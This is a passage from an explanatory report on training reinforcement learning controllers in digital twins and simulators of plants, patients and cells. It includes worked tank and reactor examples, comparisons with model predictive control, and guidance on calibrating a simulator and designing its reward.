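# Training reinforcement learning systems in digital twins of industrial and biological processes

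## What a digital twin is and how a policy learns in one

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical system, such as one gas turbine or one patient, that operators keep up to date with measurements from that system. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. Engineers and biologists combine the two because trial and error on a working plant or a living patient is slow and can do harm. The program trains in the model first, and its developers let it act on the real system only afterwards, if at all.

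Grieves described a virtual counterpart to a manufactured product in the early 2000s, and the term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 during technology planning at NASA, according to the US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). NASA's engineers meant a simulation of an individual vehicle that would use its sensor readings and its fleet's history to mirror the life of the craft in flight. People have since applied the term to factories, farms, hospitals and whole cities, and its meaning has become looser. Several experts told the National Academies' committee that no common definition exists.

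### Models, shadows and twins

The most widely used classification is based on the direction in which data flow. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, a review of the manufacturing literature, and Szántó, Csapó and Horváth (2023) reproduce the definitions in *Information Basis of Digital Twins*. A digital model exchanges no data automatically with the physical object, so it stays the same unless an engineer enters new measurements by hand. A digital shadow receives data automatically from the object but sends none back. A digital twin exchanges data automatically in both directions, so a change in the digital object directly changes the physical one. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives a computer-aided design drawing of a car as an example of a digital model, and the dashboard that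 shows the car's speed and mileage as an example of a digital shadow.

By this standard, Kritzinger and colleagues found few full twins in the literature and more models and shadows. A year later, Fuller, Fan and colleagues (2019) complained in *Digital Twin* that neither academia nor industry had helped to separate twins from general computing models and simulations. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) still blurs the terms. It describes a representation of computing work spread over several facilities. The paper considers it highly unlikely, for cybersecurity reasons, that a twin could actually control such a system, so it builds a shadow but still calls it a twin.

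The National Academies' definition is stricter than Kritzinger's scheme because it requires prediction, but looser because the return path from the digital side to the physical side may run through a person. It requires a virtual representation that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, is updated dynamically with data from that system, can predict, and informs decisions of some value. Those decisions may be fully automated, recommendations to a human, or something in between (National Academies, 2023). If an oncologist updates a model of a tumour after each scan and uses it to plan the next treatment, the National Academies would count that model as a twin. Under Kritzinger's scheme it is a shadow at most, since nothing passes back to the patient automatically.

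Prediction is the property of a digital twin that matters for training, because a learner has to find out what would happen after actions that nobody has yet taken. Even an up-to-date dashboard does not contain that information.

Few systems meet the full definition, even in its looser form. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* examined 149 studies from January 2017 to July 2024 and found that 18 of them, about 12%, met all the National Academies' criteria. Only two mentioned verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks whether a program solves its equations correctly, validation checks whether the equations represent reality well enough for the intended use, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the answers might be.

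In this report, a simulator is any program that computes how a system responds to actions. A digital twin is a simulator that models one particular physical system, is kept current with measurements, and can inform or drive that system's control. Many systems that companies sell or researchers publish as digital twins are ordinary simulators. A policy can train in either, and this report covers both.

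### One control loop in numbers

Take a small tank of water with an electric heater, standing in a room at 20 °C. The water should stay at 60 °C. Once a minute a controller reads the thermometer and sets the heater somewhere between 0 and 5 kilowatts. A toy simulator of this tank needs only one line. Each minute the water loses 5% of its excess over room temperature and gains 1 °C for every kilowatt of heating:

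next T = T − 0.05 × (T − 20) + a

Here T is the temperature now and a is the heater power in kilowatts.

The *state* is everything about the tank that affects what happens next. In the toy version, that is only the temperature; in a real tank, it would also include the temperature of the steel wall and the flow through the pipes. The *observation* is what the controller receives, here a thermometer reading, which may be noisy or lag behind the water temperature. The *action* is the heater power. The *transition* is the step from one state to the next under a given action, which the simulator calculates from the equation and which follows from physics in the real tank. The *reward* is the score for that step, and the designer has to choose how to calculate it. In this example, it is minus the distance in degrees from 60 °C after the step, minus a tenth of a point per kilowatt of heater power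 to penalize electricity use.

Suppose the water starts at 50 °C. With the heater at full power, it reaches 53.5 °C after one minute, for a reward of −6.5 − 0.5 = −7.0, and about 56.8 °C after two, for a reward of about −3.7. If the heater is off instead, the water cools to 48.5 °C after one minute and 47.1 °C after two, for rewards of −11.5 and −12.9.

The learner compares whole runs by their *return*, the sum of a run's rewards with later ones scaled down by a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the two minutes of full heating have a return of −7.0 + 0.9 × (−3.7), or about −10.3, compared with −23.1 for leaving the heater off. A higher γ gives distant rewards more weight. A reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.9, and about nine-tenths as much when γ is 0.99. In a fermentation that yields its product only on the last day,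 a low discount factor would give that product almost no weight in the learner's first-day decisions.

The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. For the tank a very simple one will do:

a = w₁ × (60 − reading) + w₂, cut off at 0 and 5 kilowatts

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 this rule heats at full power until the water is within 3 °C of the target and then settles at 60 °C, because 2 kilowatts exactly replace what the tank loses at that temperature. Learning means arriving at such weights by trial, without anyone working them out beforehand. Most policies in current research are neural networks with a great many more weights than two, but the objective has the same form:

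J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ ]

The symbol θ (theta) stands for all the policy's weights, r₀ for the reward at the first step and rₙ for the reward at the last. E denotes an average over random quantities, such as the starting temperature or the noise in the thermometer. The formula defines the quality of a policy as the discounted sum of rewards it collects in a run, averaged over many runs. Training searches for the θ that makes this average as large as possible. An *episode* is one run, and the *environment* is the simulator together with its observations, permitted actions, reward and stopping rules.

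*Reinforcement Twinning* (Schena, Marques and colleagues, 2023) uses almost this arrangement. The policy receives the gap between the measured state and the desired one, and the reward measures how closely the system follows its desired course. Two policies train side by side. The model-free one learns only from actions and their results, while the model-based one also uses a twin's equations to work out how its weights should change. A model-free learner may still train entirely inside a simulator, but it doesn't use the simulator's equations. Meanwhile, the twin adjusts to incoming measurements. The policy that performs better acts on the real system, and if the other stops improving, it learns from the better one.

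The team tried this on simplified computer models of a wind turbine, a flapping-wing aircraft and a cryogenic storage tank. In each case, each of the two policies benefited from the other's experience. These results support the method, but no one has yet confirmed it on a real machine.

### Controllers and language models

In an industrial plant, the policy often issues set-points, which are target values for a temperature, flow or pressure. Simpler controllers already on the equipment adjust the heaters and valves to hold those values. The policy acts many times over a long episode, and an early action may take hours to show its effect.

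A language model can also be the policy. Its training usually combines several stages: the model first learns to predict missing words in large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning is among the later stages (Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*). In that stage, the observation is a question, the action is the model's answer, and the reward is a score for that answer, which a simulator can supply. If the question is which gene to switch off to slow a cell's growth, the score may come from a virtual cell model, which predicts how a cell's state changes after a drug or a genetic change.

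In the simplest version of reinforcement learning for a language model, each episode has a single step, so the return equals the reward and the discount factor γ drops out. The model receives one reward per answer, and if that reward is wrong, nothing later in the episode offsets it. A controller trained in a faulty simulator encounters the fault repeatedly, and the errors can accumulate over an episode as one wrong temperature leads to the next.

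### How data move between learner, twin and plant

In *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, Liu and David (2025) proposed a framework with three components: the AI system under training, the digital twin (a model and the simulator that runs it), and the physical twin, their term for the real system. The tank example has so far left out the physical twin, which is the real tank.

Training begins when the learner sends the simulator a *query* containing an action, say 5 kilowatts at 50 °C. The simulator returns *simulated data*, here a temperature of 53.5 °C. Reinforcement learning repeats this exchange constantly, with a small amount of data each time. Other kinds of deep learning may need only one query, for which the simulator returns one large batch of data.

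A second circuit runs between the twin and the real system. The twin *observes* the tank and receives *real data*, either passively, by logging sensor readings, or actively, by running an experiment such as a minute at full power from a temperature that the logs never cover. Liu and David point out that passive logging yields a lot of data but little information, while an experiment yields less data that bears directly on the gap in the model.

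The *update* then corrects the model to match what the twin has observed. Suppose the tank's insulation wears out and the loss rises from 5% to 8% a minute. The policy above, if unchanged, would now let the water settle at about 58.9 °C, and a simulator that still assumed 5% would not show this. After the update corrects the loss rate, further training can raise w₂ to about 3.2 and return the water to its target temperature. Training can pause until the update is complete, or it can continue on the old model, which is faster but harder to program.

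Some twins update on a schedule. Others update when a query falls outside the simulator's validity range, meaning the states and actions for which someone has checked it against reality. Learners that explore by trial and error are likely to produce such queries.

The last stage is *control*. The policy may control the plant from within the twin, or its developers may copy it onto the plant's own hardware. Liu and David add a third option, in which the learner acts directly on the real system and the twin only allows or blocks its actions. They do not count this option alone as training by digital twin, but it can follow simulated training to adapt a policy to the actual equipment.

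A digital twin without the control flow is a digital shadow. If it also lacks live observation, leaving only old records to fit the model, it is a digital model. A policy can train in any of the three because it can still query the model and receive simulated data.

### What researchers have trained in digital twins

Liu and David derived the framework from a survey of 22 studies gathered up to June 2024, 18 of which used reinforcement learning. Half of the studies concerned communication networks, mostly wireless ones, and six concerned robots and automated vehicles. Two were about manufacturing, and there was one each on energy, agriculture and urban settings. No category covered medicine or cell biology. Only one of the manufacturing studies trained a policy by reinforcement learning, while the other used its twin to generate labelled data for a different kind of learning.

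Of the 22 studies, 13 (59%) had some way to update the simulator, 11 automatically and 2 on demand. Liu and David class 19 of the 22 systems as digital twins, but comparing their list of architectures with their list of update methods shows that 7 of those 19 never update the simulator, so they are not digital twins under the National Academies' definition. The one manufacturing policy comes from this group of 7.

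These counts need some caution because the studies described their simulation methods poorly, scoring 45.5% on that point in Liu and David's quality check. Some may have updated their simulators without reporting it. The search was also narrow. Liu and David found four studies by searching databases for "AI simulation" alongside "digital twin" or "digital shadow", and found the rest through hand searches, their own knowledge and citation tracking. They would probably have missed a chemical engineering study that trained a controller on a reactor model and called the model a simulator. The survey therefore represents work labelled as digital twins fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how much training happens in simulated reactors, patients and cells, where most of the relevant studies use other names.

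## When to train in a simulator instead of on the real system

Reinforcement learning needs many trials, and trials on the real system are slow, costly or dangerous. In a simulator, engineers can restart a trial from any point and run many at once. These reasons for training in a simulator are easy to defend for most plants and patients. Another reason is that a simulator can score outcomes nobody has measured, but this depends on how accurate the simulator is, and engineers who have an accurate one may not need reinforcement learning at all.

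### From real trials to simulated ones

Maximilian Bloor and colleagues built *PC-Gym* (2024), an open-source set of simulated chemical processes, and gave each learner 50,000 control steps on each of four processes. In their stirred-tank reactor, a water-cooled reaction vessel, 60 steps cover 25 minutes, so the training would take about two weeks on a real reactor. In their extraction column and crystalliser, each step lasts an hour, so the same training would take 5.7 years. These figures are for one training run. In *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, Nan Jiang (2025) points out that training on a new problem can take many attempts even in a fast simulator. His students commonly need weeks or months before their code works at all.

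Real trials also cost money, and one bad action can overheat a reactor whose reaction gives off heat. Jiang notes that collecting new data in clinical trials easily takes months, and even a new policy for recommending products on a website often needs internal approval before it can run.

A simulator can be reset to an earlier state almost instantly. Suppose the learner heats the water in the previous section's tank from 50 °C at full power for two minutes, reaches 56.8 °C, and then has to test what would have happened with the heater off. The real tank takes about four minutes to cool back to 50 °C, while the simulator program only has to change one number. A living culture can't be reset, so a laboratory that wants to compare two feeding schedules from day three onwards needs two batches, which will never be quite alike.

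The fourth premise is weaker. If the tank's operators never let it go above 65 °C, the simulator's equation still gives a prediction for 80 °C, but there are no measurements to check it against. Confidence in that prediction therefore depends on the reasons for believing that the equation still applies at 80 °C.

### The cost of 100,000 fermentations

Suppose training requires 100,000 trial fermentations of ten days each. One reactor would take about 2,740 years to run them, and a hundred reactors would take 27 years. If a simulator computes each fermentation in one second on one processor core, 100 cores would finish them all in about 17 minutes.

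This estimate leaves out the time needed to build and check the simulator. Checking it requires real fermentations. If engineers need 20 of them, one reactor is busy for 200 days, and the 17 minutes of computing are negligible by comparison. The estimate also assumes that each simulated fermentation takes one second. A model that calculates how the liquid flows and mixes might take an hour, in which case the same 100 cores would need about six weeks. For some systems, building a simulator may not be feasible. When Jiang proposed simulating a wireless network, his collaborator replied that modelling the reflections of the radio beams would be a huge research project in itself.

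The calculation also overstates how much experimentation the real reactor would need, because an engineer wouldn't run 100,000 fermentations in it. They would plan a few dozen experiments and choose each one carefully. The calculation shows that learning by mass trial and error is impossible on a real reactor, but it doesn't show whether simulated training is the cheapest way to improve the fermentation.

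### Why language models need something to score them

In training language models, the scarce resource is a reliable score. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a model's code against tests, in seconds and for almost nothing. These checks give the same result every time, although code can pass its tests and still be badly designed. Most physical and biological claims can't be checked this way. For example, somebody has to grow cells to test a model's prediction that switching off a certain gene slows a cancer cell's growth.

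Kourabi and Patel (2026) write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and takes hours or more, whereas a model can attempt a coding task 64 times at trivial cost. They also report that DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks. At $500 per experiment, making 64 attempts at each of that many biological questions would cost about $790 million.

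Scoring an output in a simulator requires only computation. For example, rbio1, a language model for biology, was trained on the predictions of a virtual cell model, which are less expensive to obtain than correct answers from experiments but may be wrong.

### What AI companies spend on environments

AI companies already pay large sums for training environments. Chris Barber and JS Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year. Actual spending may have differed. Even the full amount would be small compared with Anthropic's spending on computing, which reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

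Most simulators on sale imitate software. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them. They found that mathematics and coding came first, and that office work, such as filing reports or updating customer records, was growing fast. A copy of a website cost about $20,000, a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack about $300,000, and a single task usually between $200 and $2,000. The data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz that reinforcement learning made up over half of its training work (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). His example is an imitation banking website.

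None of these accounts mentions the purchase of a simulated reactor, patient or cell. The nearest case is Periodic Labs, a start-up seeking to automate scientific research, which launched with $300 million in September 2025, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* (2026). Under the plan Kourabi and Patel describe, language models test their ideas in increasingly accurate simulators, and the results inform physical experiments. The share of the $300 million that pays for simulators is not public. The billion-dollar figure is therefore evidence of demand for environments with scores that are easy to obtain and check, but it provides little evidence about demand for simulated physics or biology.

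### Learning without a simulator

A policy can learn directly on the real system if trials are quick and mistakes are harmless, or if engineers start it from a safe controller and let it make only small changes. This avoids simulator error, but learning is slow, and small changes may never lead to a much better way of running the plant.

Learning from logged data, called offline reinforcement learning, avoids new trials, but the logs may cover too narrow a range of actions. If the tank's operators always used about 2 kilowatts near 60 °C, the log contains no evidence of whether 4 would have been better. Logs can also be misleading. Because doctors tend to give the stronger drug to sicker patients, a system trained only on doses and deaths may wrongly treat the drug as the cause of the deaths. More records of the same kind would fix neither problem.

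Another approach is to reduce the cost of real trials by automating the laboratory. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has demonstrated a loop in which its GPT-5 model proposed changes to a laboratory protocol, received the results and tried again without human intervention. They also report that the start-up Medra is building a robotic biology laboratory to produce data for AI developers. Robots can run experiments in parallel and more consistently than people, but cultures still take time to grow and use up materials. Automated laboratories therefore suit problems that need hundreds or thousands of trials better than problems that need millions. They can also produce the measurements needed to check a simulator, so a project may benefit from using both.

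### Optimizing the model directly

The most serious objection to simulated training comes from control engineering. Anyone with a good model of a plant can use it to optimize the plant directly, without training a policy. *Model predictive control* does this while the plant runs. For the tank, the controller reads the thermometer, uses the equation to search for the best heater settings over the next ten minutes, applies the first setting, and repeats the search a minute later with a new reading.

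This method needs no training. If the operator changes the target temperature, the next search uses the new target, and a limit such as "never above 65 °C" is a constraint on the search. Each new reading also corrects some of the error in the last forecast. A learner trained in a simulator seems to add nothing, because the search already finds something close to the best action when the model is accurate, and the learner practises on the same errors when it isn't.

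Bloor and colleagues compared the two approaches on their four processes using three standard learning algorithms: deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), soft actor-critic (SAC) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). The table shows the predictive controller's median return minus the learned policy's, on a normalized scale where 0 means a tie.

| Simulated process | DDPG | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
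| Stirred-tank reactor | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| Extraction column | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.474 |
| Crystalliser | 0.304 | 0.246 | 0.211 |
| Four connected water tanks | 0.950 | 0.579 | 0.743 |

Predictive control won all twelve comparisons, but it was given a perfect model, the true state of the process and every future disturbance, while the learned policies worked from noisy measurements. The learned policies also used default settings and a single random seed. Bloor and colleagues intended the predictive controller as an upper benchmark, so the results measure how far each policy fell short of near-perfect control, not how it would compare with a predictive controller in a real plant. The gap depended strongly on the algorithm. On the extraction column, SAC almost matched the predictive controller, while PPO performed far worse.

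Another *PC-Gym* test showed that trained policies can do worse outside the conditions they were trained on. DDPG and SAC learned to hold the reactor's temperature steady with feed temperatures from 330 to 370 kelvin. SAC did better within that range, but when the feed was at 375 kelvin, its policy overreacted and the reactor temperature spiked. SAC's performance gap to the predictive controller was then about seven times its average within the training range, and DDPG's was about three times its own average.

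*To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) made a fairer comparison. It gave the predictive controller a flawed model, tuned both sides, and trained each learning algorithm five times. Predictive control still did better on four of the five problems. In a stirred-tank reactor whose model had the wrong reaction rates, the best learner scored 1% worse. The reactor changes slowly, so the predictive controller had time to correct for its model's mistakes. For a small drone whose model left out the way air pushes back near the ground, the learner scored 13% worse. The learners also did worse, by 2% and 6%, on two versions of a standard problem in which a moving cart balances a pole despite random disturbances.

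All five SAC policies beat predictive control when the cart ran on a rough, uneven track that the predictive controller's model did not account for. Their cost function values were about 8% lower on average, although PPO failed to learn the task. Schulte and colleagues cite two earlier studies with a similar pattern. Lin and colleagues (2021) found that reinforcement learning beat predictive control of a car's cruising speed when the model's errors were large and roughly matched it when they were small. Koryakovskiy and colleagues (2017) found that predictive control worked better on a cart and pendulum if engineers could measure the system's parameters, but that reinforcement learning did better once the model was wrong enough.

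These wins do not necessarily carry over to training in a simulator. The learner on the rough track practiced with the track's force present, and it would have had no such advantage if it had trained in a simulator without that force. The result does carry over when engineers have a detailed simulator but run predictive control on a simplified model because the detailed one is too slow to search at every control step. If one run takes a second and each decision needs 10,000 runs, a single processor core takes almost three hours to choose an action. That is fast enough for a daily feeding decision in a fermentation but too slow for a valve that moves every minute. Reinforcement learning runs the slow simulations during training, so the finished policy can respond in a fraction of a second.

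Training in a simulator can also help when much of the system is random or hidden, because the learner optimizes average performance over many simulated runs, while the simplest predictive controllers plan for a single forecast. Other predictive controllers plan for a range of disturbances. The two approaches can also be combined, for example by training a policy to correct a predictive controller's actions. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys such combinations.

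A version of the objection applies to language models. If a virtual cell model can score an answer about a gene, a biologist could use it directly instead of the language model. Training the language model is worthwhile only if it can then do something the simulator cannot, such as answer questions that the simulator cannot represent.

### Two jobs for a simulator

All of this assumes that the simulator's job is to produce the policy that will run on the real system. Jiang argues that simulators have a second job, and that people who confuse the two misunderstand each other, as he and his collaborator did over the wireless network. He calls a simulator for the first job a "digital twin", by which he means any near-exact replica, whether or not live data keep it current. He calls a simulator for the second job a "vibe simulator". It reproduces the system's essential behaviour roughly and with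 few resources. Engineers use it to find mistakes in their training pipeline before they work on the real system, and they throw away the policy it produces.

In an accurate replica, the learner may do things that are impossible in reality, such as returning to an earlier state or running a million experiments, because only the final policy matters. A rough simulator is for testing whether the learning method can work within the real system's limits, so the learner should face the same limits there. Suppose a hospital will supply records of 2,000 patients and permit no experiments. The developers should generate 2,000 simulated records under a simulated version of current practice, train on those alone, and test the resulting policy in the simulator. A method that fails this test will very probably fail on the real records, while success justifies only a trial.

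The distinction matters most for patients and cells, where Jiang doubts that accurate replicas are feasible in the foreseeable future. He argues from experience, gives no measurements, and concedes that his essay may contain "some armchair theorizing". Still, a rough simulator requires few resources and can rule out methods that have no chance of working.

### A decision procedure

Schulte and colleagues ran their five contests to check a screening test that engineers can apply before any training. It needs a model and some measured runs of the system. The first part works out how large the disturbances must be to explain the measurements, then simulates random disturbances of that size. Two predictive controllers face them, one that assumes no disturbances and one that knows them all in advance. The *knowledge advantage* κ (kappa) is

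κ = average of (1 − cost with full knowledge ÷ cost without it)

If full knowledge lowers the cost from 100 to 60, κ is 0.4. For the reactor with the wrong reaction rates, κ was 0.003, so better knowledge could hardly have improved control, and the test stopped at that point. For the cart with noise in all its states, κ was 0.88.

If κ is high, the second part of the test looks for a pattern in the model's errors. It measures how strongly the errors depend on the state and action just before them, then compares the result with the dependence that appears by chance when errors from one run are paired with states from another. The noisy cart scored 0 because random noise has no pattern to learn, while the rough track scored 0.98 out of 1. A pass means only that learning may help. On the four problems where learning performed worse, the test took between 3 and 10 minutes, compared with 21 minutes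 to more than three hours for tuning and training the best learner. However, the test scales badly, and with ten measured outputs the first part alone took more than two hours.

Combined with the costs above, the test suggests this order of work:

1. Measure how well the present controller does and estimate what an improvement would be worth. If that is less than the cost of a simulator and its checks, look only at the cheaper options below.
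2. If a usable model exists, build a predictive controller on it and run the screening test. If κ is low, or the model's errors show no pattern, keep the predictive controller.
3. Otherwise, multiply the number of trials a learner would need by the time, cost and risk of each. If the total is acceptable, train on the real system.
4. If it is not, decide whether a simulator could be accurate for the states and actions that the learner will visit, including the bad ones, and price the real experiments needed to check it. If the price is acceptable, train the final policy there and compare it with the predictive controller from step 2.
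5. If no such simulator is feasible, examine the logs. If they contain a good variety of actions, rehearse the whole pipeline on a rough simulator and then train on the logs.
6. If the logs are too narrow, pay for new experiments, by hand or in an automated laboratory. If those cost too much, leave the present controller in charge.

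## Building a simulator of an industrial process for training

Engineers who train in simulation often have to write the simulator themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), who built *SMPL*, a set of simulated manufacturing processes, say researchers had rarely tried deep reinforcement learning on manufacturing plants partly because they lacked high-fidelity simulations.

The steps below follow one example, a cooled stirred-tank reactor. Liquid containing a chemical, A, flows into a stirred 100-litre vessel at 100 litres a minute. The reaction turns A into a product, B, and releases heat. Coolant in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues trained policies on a simulation of this reactor in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023), and the calculations here use their parameters.

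### Choosing the decision

The designer first chooses what the policy will set. In Bo and colleagues' version, the policy sets the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 kelvin and has to keep the reactor's temperature between 345 and 355 kelvin.

The policy could instead tune a conventional controller that still controls the coolant. Most plants use PID controllers, which respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a number called a gain. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) sets permitted ranges for such gains in a similar reactor. *PC-Gym* describes how Lawrence and colleagues made the policy itself a PID controller, so that it could run on a plant's existing hardware and engineers could read its settings. Such a policy is less flexible, because a handful of gains can express far fewer rules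 than a neural network can.

A policy is easier to learn when it controls fewer things. Ma, Kassler and colleagues (2022), in *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Zero Defect Smart Forging*, built a twin of a Swedish furnace that heats steel bars in five zones. They fixed the power in the first two zones and let the policy set it in the other three, because the policy performed better that way. They also used a grid search to choose beforehand how the bar would move back and forth during production stops.

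### Writing the balances

A balance is an account of what enters, leaves, appears and disappears. The reactor needs one for chemical A and one for heat:

dc/dt = (1 − c) − k × c

dT/dt = (350 − T) + 209 × k × c − 2.09 × (T − Tc)

k = k₀ × exp(−(E/R) / T)

Here c is the concentration of A in moles per litre, T is the reactor temperature and Tc is the coolant temperature, both in kelvin, and time is in minutes. The feed arrives at 1 mole per litre and 350 kelvin. Flow divided by volume is 1 per minute, so the first brackets have no factor in front of them. The coefficient 209 is the temperature rise in kelvin if 1 mole per litre reacted without cooling, and 2.09 measures how readily heat passes into the jacket.

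The *rate constant* k gives the speed of the reaction. It rises steeply with temperature according to the Arrhenius law in the third line, with k₀ = 7.2 × 10¹⁰ per minute and E/R = 8,750 kelvin. E is the activation energy, the minimum energy molecules need to react, and R is the gas constant.

At 350 kelvin, k is 1.0 per minute. In the first balance, the concentration then stops changing when 1 − c = c, so c is 0.5. With coolant at 300 kelvin, the reaction heats the liquid by 209 × 1.0 × 0.5, or about 104.6 kelvin a minute, and the jacket cools it by the same amount, 2.09 × 50. The feed is also at 350 kelvin, so it doesn't change the temperature. Concentration and temperature both stay constant, so the reactor is in a *steady state*.

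This steady state is unstable. If the reactor runs 1 kelvin too warm and the concentration has had time to adjust, the reaction heats the liquid by an extra 3.7 kelvin a minute, while the feed and the jacket together remove only an extra 3.1, so the temperature keeps climbing. A reactor that starts at 351 kelvin and 0.5 moles per litre passes the 355-kelvin limit in about 25 seconds if nobody changes the coolant. One that starts slightly too cold cools towards another steady state near 324.5 kelvin, where it converts only about 12% of its feed. The equations have a third steady state near 369.7 kelvin, which is also unstable.

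The balances also determine how often the policy must act. Near 350 kelvin, small deviations grow as e^(2.83t), or about 17-fold a minute. If the policy acted once a minute, an error of 0.3 kelvin could grow past 5 kelvin before the next action. This example therefore uses six-second steps. Other reactors allow longer intervals. Schulte and colleagues sampled theirs once a minute for ten hours, and the controller in *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Koopman Models for Economic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2023) acts on a slower benchmark reactor once an hour.

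### Mechanistic, learned and hybrid models

The two balances form a mechanistic model, which is built from known laws. Engineers could instead fit a neural network to plant logs, so that it predicts the temperature and concentration six seconds ahead from their current values and the coolant setting. This learned model requires no knowledge of the chemistry and runs fast, but if the logs come from near 350 kelvin, it is unreliable at 370. The mechanistic model's rate law may also fail at 370, but its balances will still account for all of the A.

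A hybrid model keeps the balances and learns only the part that engineers have no equation for. It makes sense when they trust the balances but doubt one of the rates in them, such as the heat transfer through the reactor's jacket, which worsens as deposits build up on the wall. Ma and colleagues' furnace twin is a simple case. It calculates the temperature of each segment of the bar from a heat balance but takes the efficiency of the heating coils from plant data. That efficiency is about 90% until the steel reaches roughly 800 °C and loses its magnetism, then falls to as little as 20%.

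For some plants, a simulator should start from the timing of events rather than from balances. In an electroplating line, hoists carry parts from bath to bath, and the simulator has to capture when each part enters and leaves a bath. *Reinforcement Learning in a Digital Twin for Galvano Hoist Scheduling* (May, Schäfer and Kaiser, 2025) uses a discrete-event simulation, in which the clock jumps from one event to the next. It fits probability distributions to the plant's records to represent uncertain durations, such as loading times.

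### Calibration

Calibration means choosing parameters so that the simulator's output matches measurements. A close match can still conceal a serious error. Suppose the reactor's true E/R is 9,625 kelvin, 10% higher than in the simulator, and its true k₀ is about 8.8 × 10¹¹ per minute. The two errors cancel at 350 kelvin and nowhere else:

| Temperature | k with E/R = 8,750 K | k with E/R = 9,625 K |
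|---|---|---|
| 345 K | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 350 K | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 355 K | 1.42 | 1.47 |
| 370 K | 3.86 | 4.42 |

With coolant at 300 kelvin, both versions have a steady state at 350 kelvin and 0.5 moles per litre. A year of steady readings at that point would be the same for both, however accurate the instruments. A well-run plant produces this kind of record because its controllers hold it at the conditions its operators choose.

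The difference matters most when something goes wrong. At 370 kelvin, the real reaction would run about 14% faster than the simulated one at the same concentration. Even at 350 kelvin, small deviations would grow about 40-fold a minute in the real reactor, compared with 17-fold in the simulator. A policy that had learned to correct them just in time in the simulator would be too slow on the real reactor.

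Engineers can distinguish the two versions by measuring k at different temperatures. Under the Arrhenius law, the logarithm of k plotted against 1/T is a straight line with slope −E/R, so finding the slope requires measurements at two or more temperatures. If k is measured at 345 and 355 kelvin with an uncertainty of 2% each time, the resulting E/R is uncertain by about 350 kelvin, just precise enough to detect an error of 875 kelvin. A wider temperature range would reduce the uncertainty, but the plant's operating limits prevent this. Tests in a small laboratory vessel could cover a wider range, or operators could deliberately disturb the reactor and record how fast the deviation grows.

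Changes in other parameters can also offset each other. Because the feed enters at 350 kelvin, raising the parameters 209 and 2.09 by 10% each doesn't change the steady state. Engineers should therefore keep every set of parameters that fits the data, and can later train a policy across all of them.

### Sensors, delays and actuator limits

The simulator described so far gives the policy the exact temperature immediately. A real thermometer sits in a metal sleeve, so its reading lags behind the liquid's temperature, and a device that measures concentration may take minutes to return a result.

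A simple control rule might lower the coolant temperature by 3 kelvin for every kelvin the reactor is above 350 K, and raise it by the same ratio when the reactor is below. If the readings are instant and the coolant responds at once, the rule holds the reactor steady. If the readings arrive more than about nine seconds late, the corrections come at the wrong moments and the temperature swings grow. The rule would therefore score highly in a simulator that leaves out the delay but fail on the real reactor, and a learner trained in that simulator could settle on a similar rule.

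The simulator should also supply only the observations that the plant can supply. Ma and colleagues' policy observed the temperature of every segment of the steel bar, but the real furnace has pyrometers, which measure temperature from emitted radiation, only in the gaps between coils. Ahmed, Azzalin and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Manufacturing*, addressed this in a later system for the same furnace, where the policy for the third zone can train on the zone's four real sensor positions or on 15 "virtual" ones. If it trains on the virtual ones, software at the plant estimates their temperatures by interpolating between the four real readings. This provides all 15 inputs to the policy but adds no information about the temperatures between the pyrometers.

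Actuators need to be modeled with the same care. The coolant can't go below 285 kelvin, so once the reactor reaches 355 kelvin, the rule above can't lower the coolant temperature any further. A real jacket also takes time to change temperature. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) includes the jacket temperature as a separate state in its reactor model, and its policy sets the heat flow instead of the coolant temperature. In the furnace, the policy chooses the power, but the plant takes voltages as input. To convert between them, Ahmed and colleagues multiply the old voltage by the square root of the ratio of new to old power, so doubling the power takes about 1.41 times the voltage.

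### The reward

Suppose the product is worth $0.10 per mole, and each kelvin by which the plant chills the coolant below 315 costs $0.02 a minute. These prices are invented. For a step of Δt minutes the reward is:

r = [0.10 × 100 × (1 − c) − 0.02 × (315 − Tc)] × Δt − penalty if T > 355

The first term is the value of the product leaving the reactor, the second is the cost of energy, and the third is the temperature limit. The table shows what the reactor earns if a controller holds it at each of several temperatures.

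| Reactor temperature | Coolant needed | Product per minute | Earnings per minute before any penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 K | 301.6 K | 41 mol | $3.84 |
| 350 K | 300.0 K | 50 mol | $4.70 |
| 355 K | 298.7 K | 59 mol | $5.54 |
| 370 K | 300.1 K | 79 mol | $7.65 |

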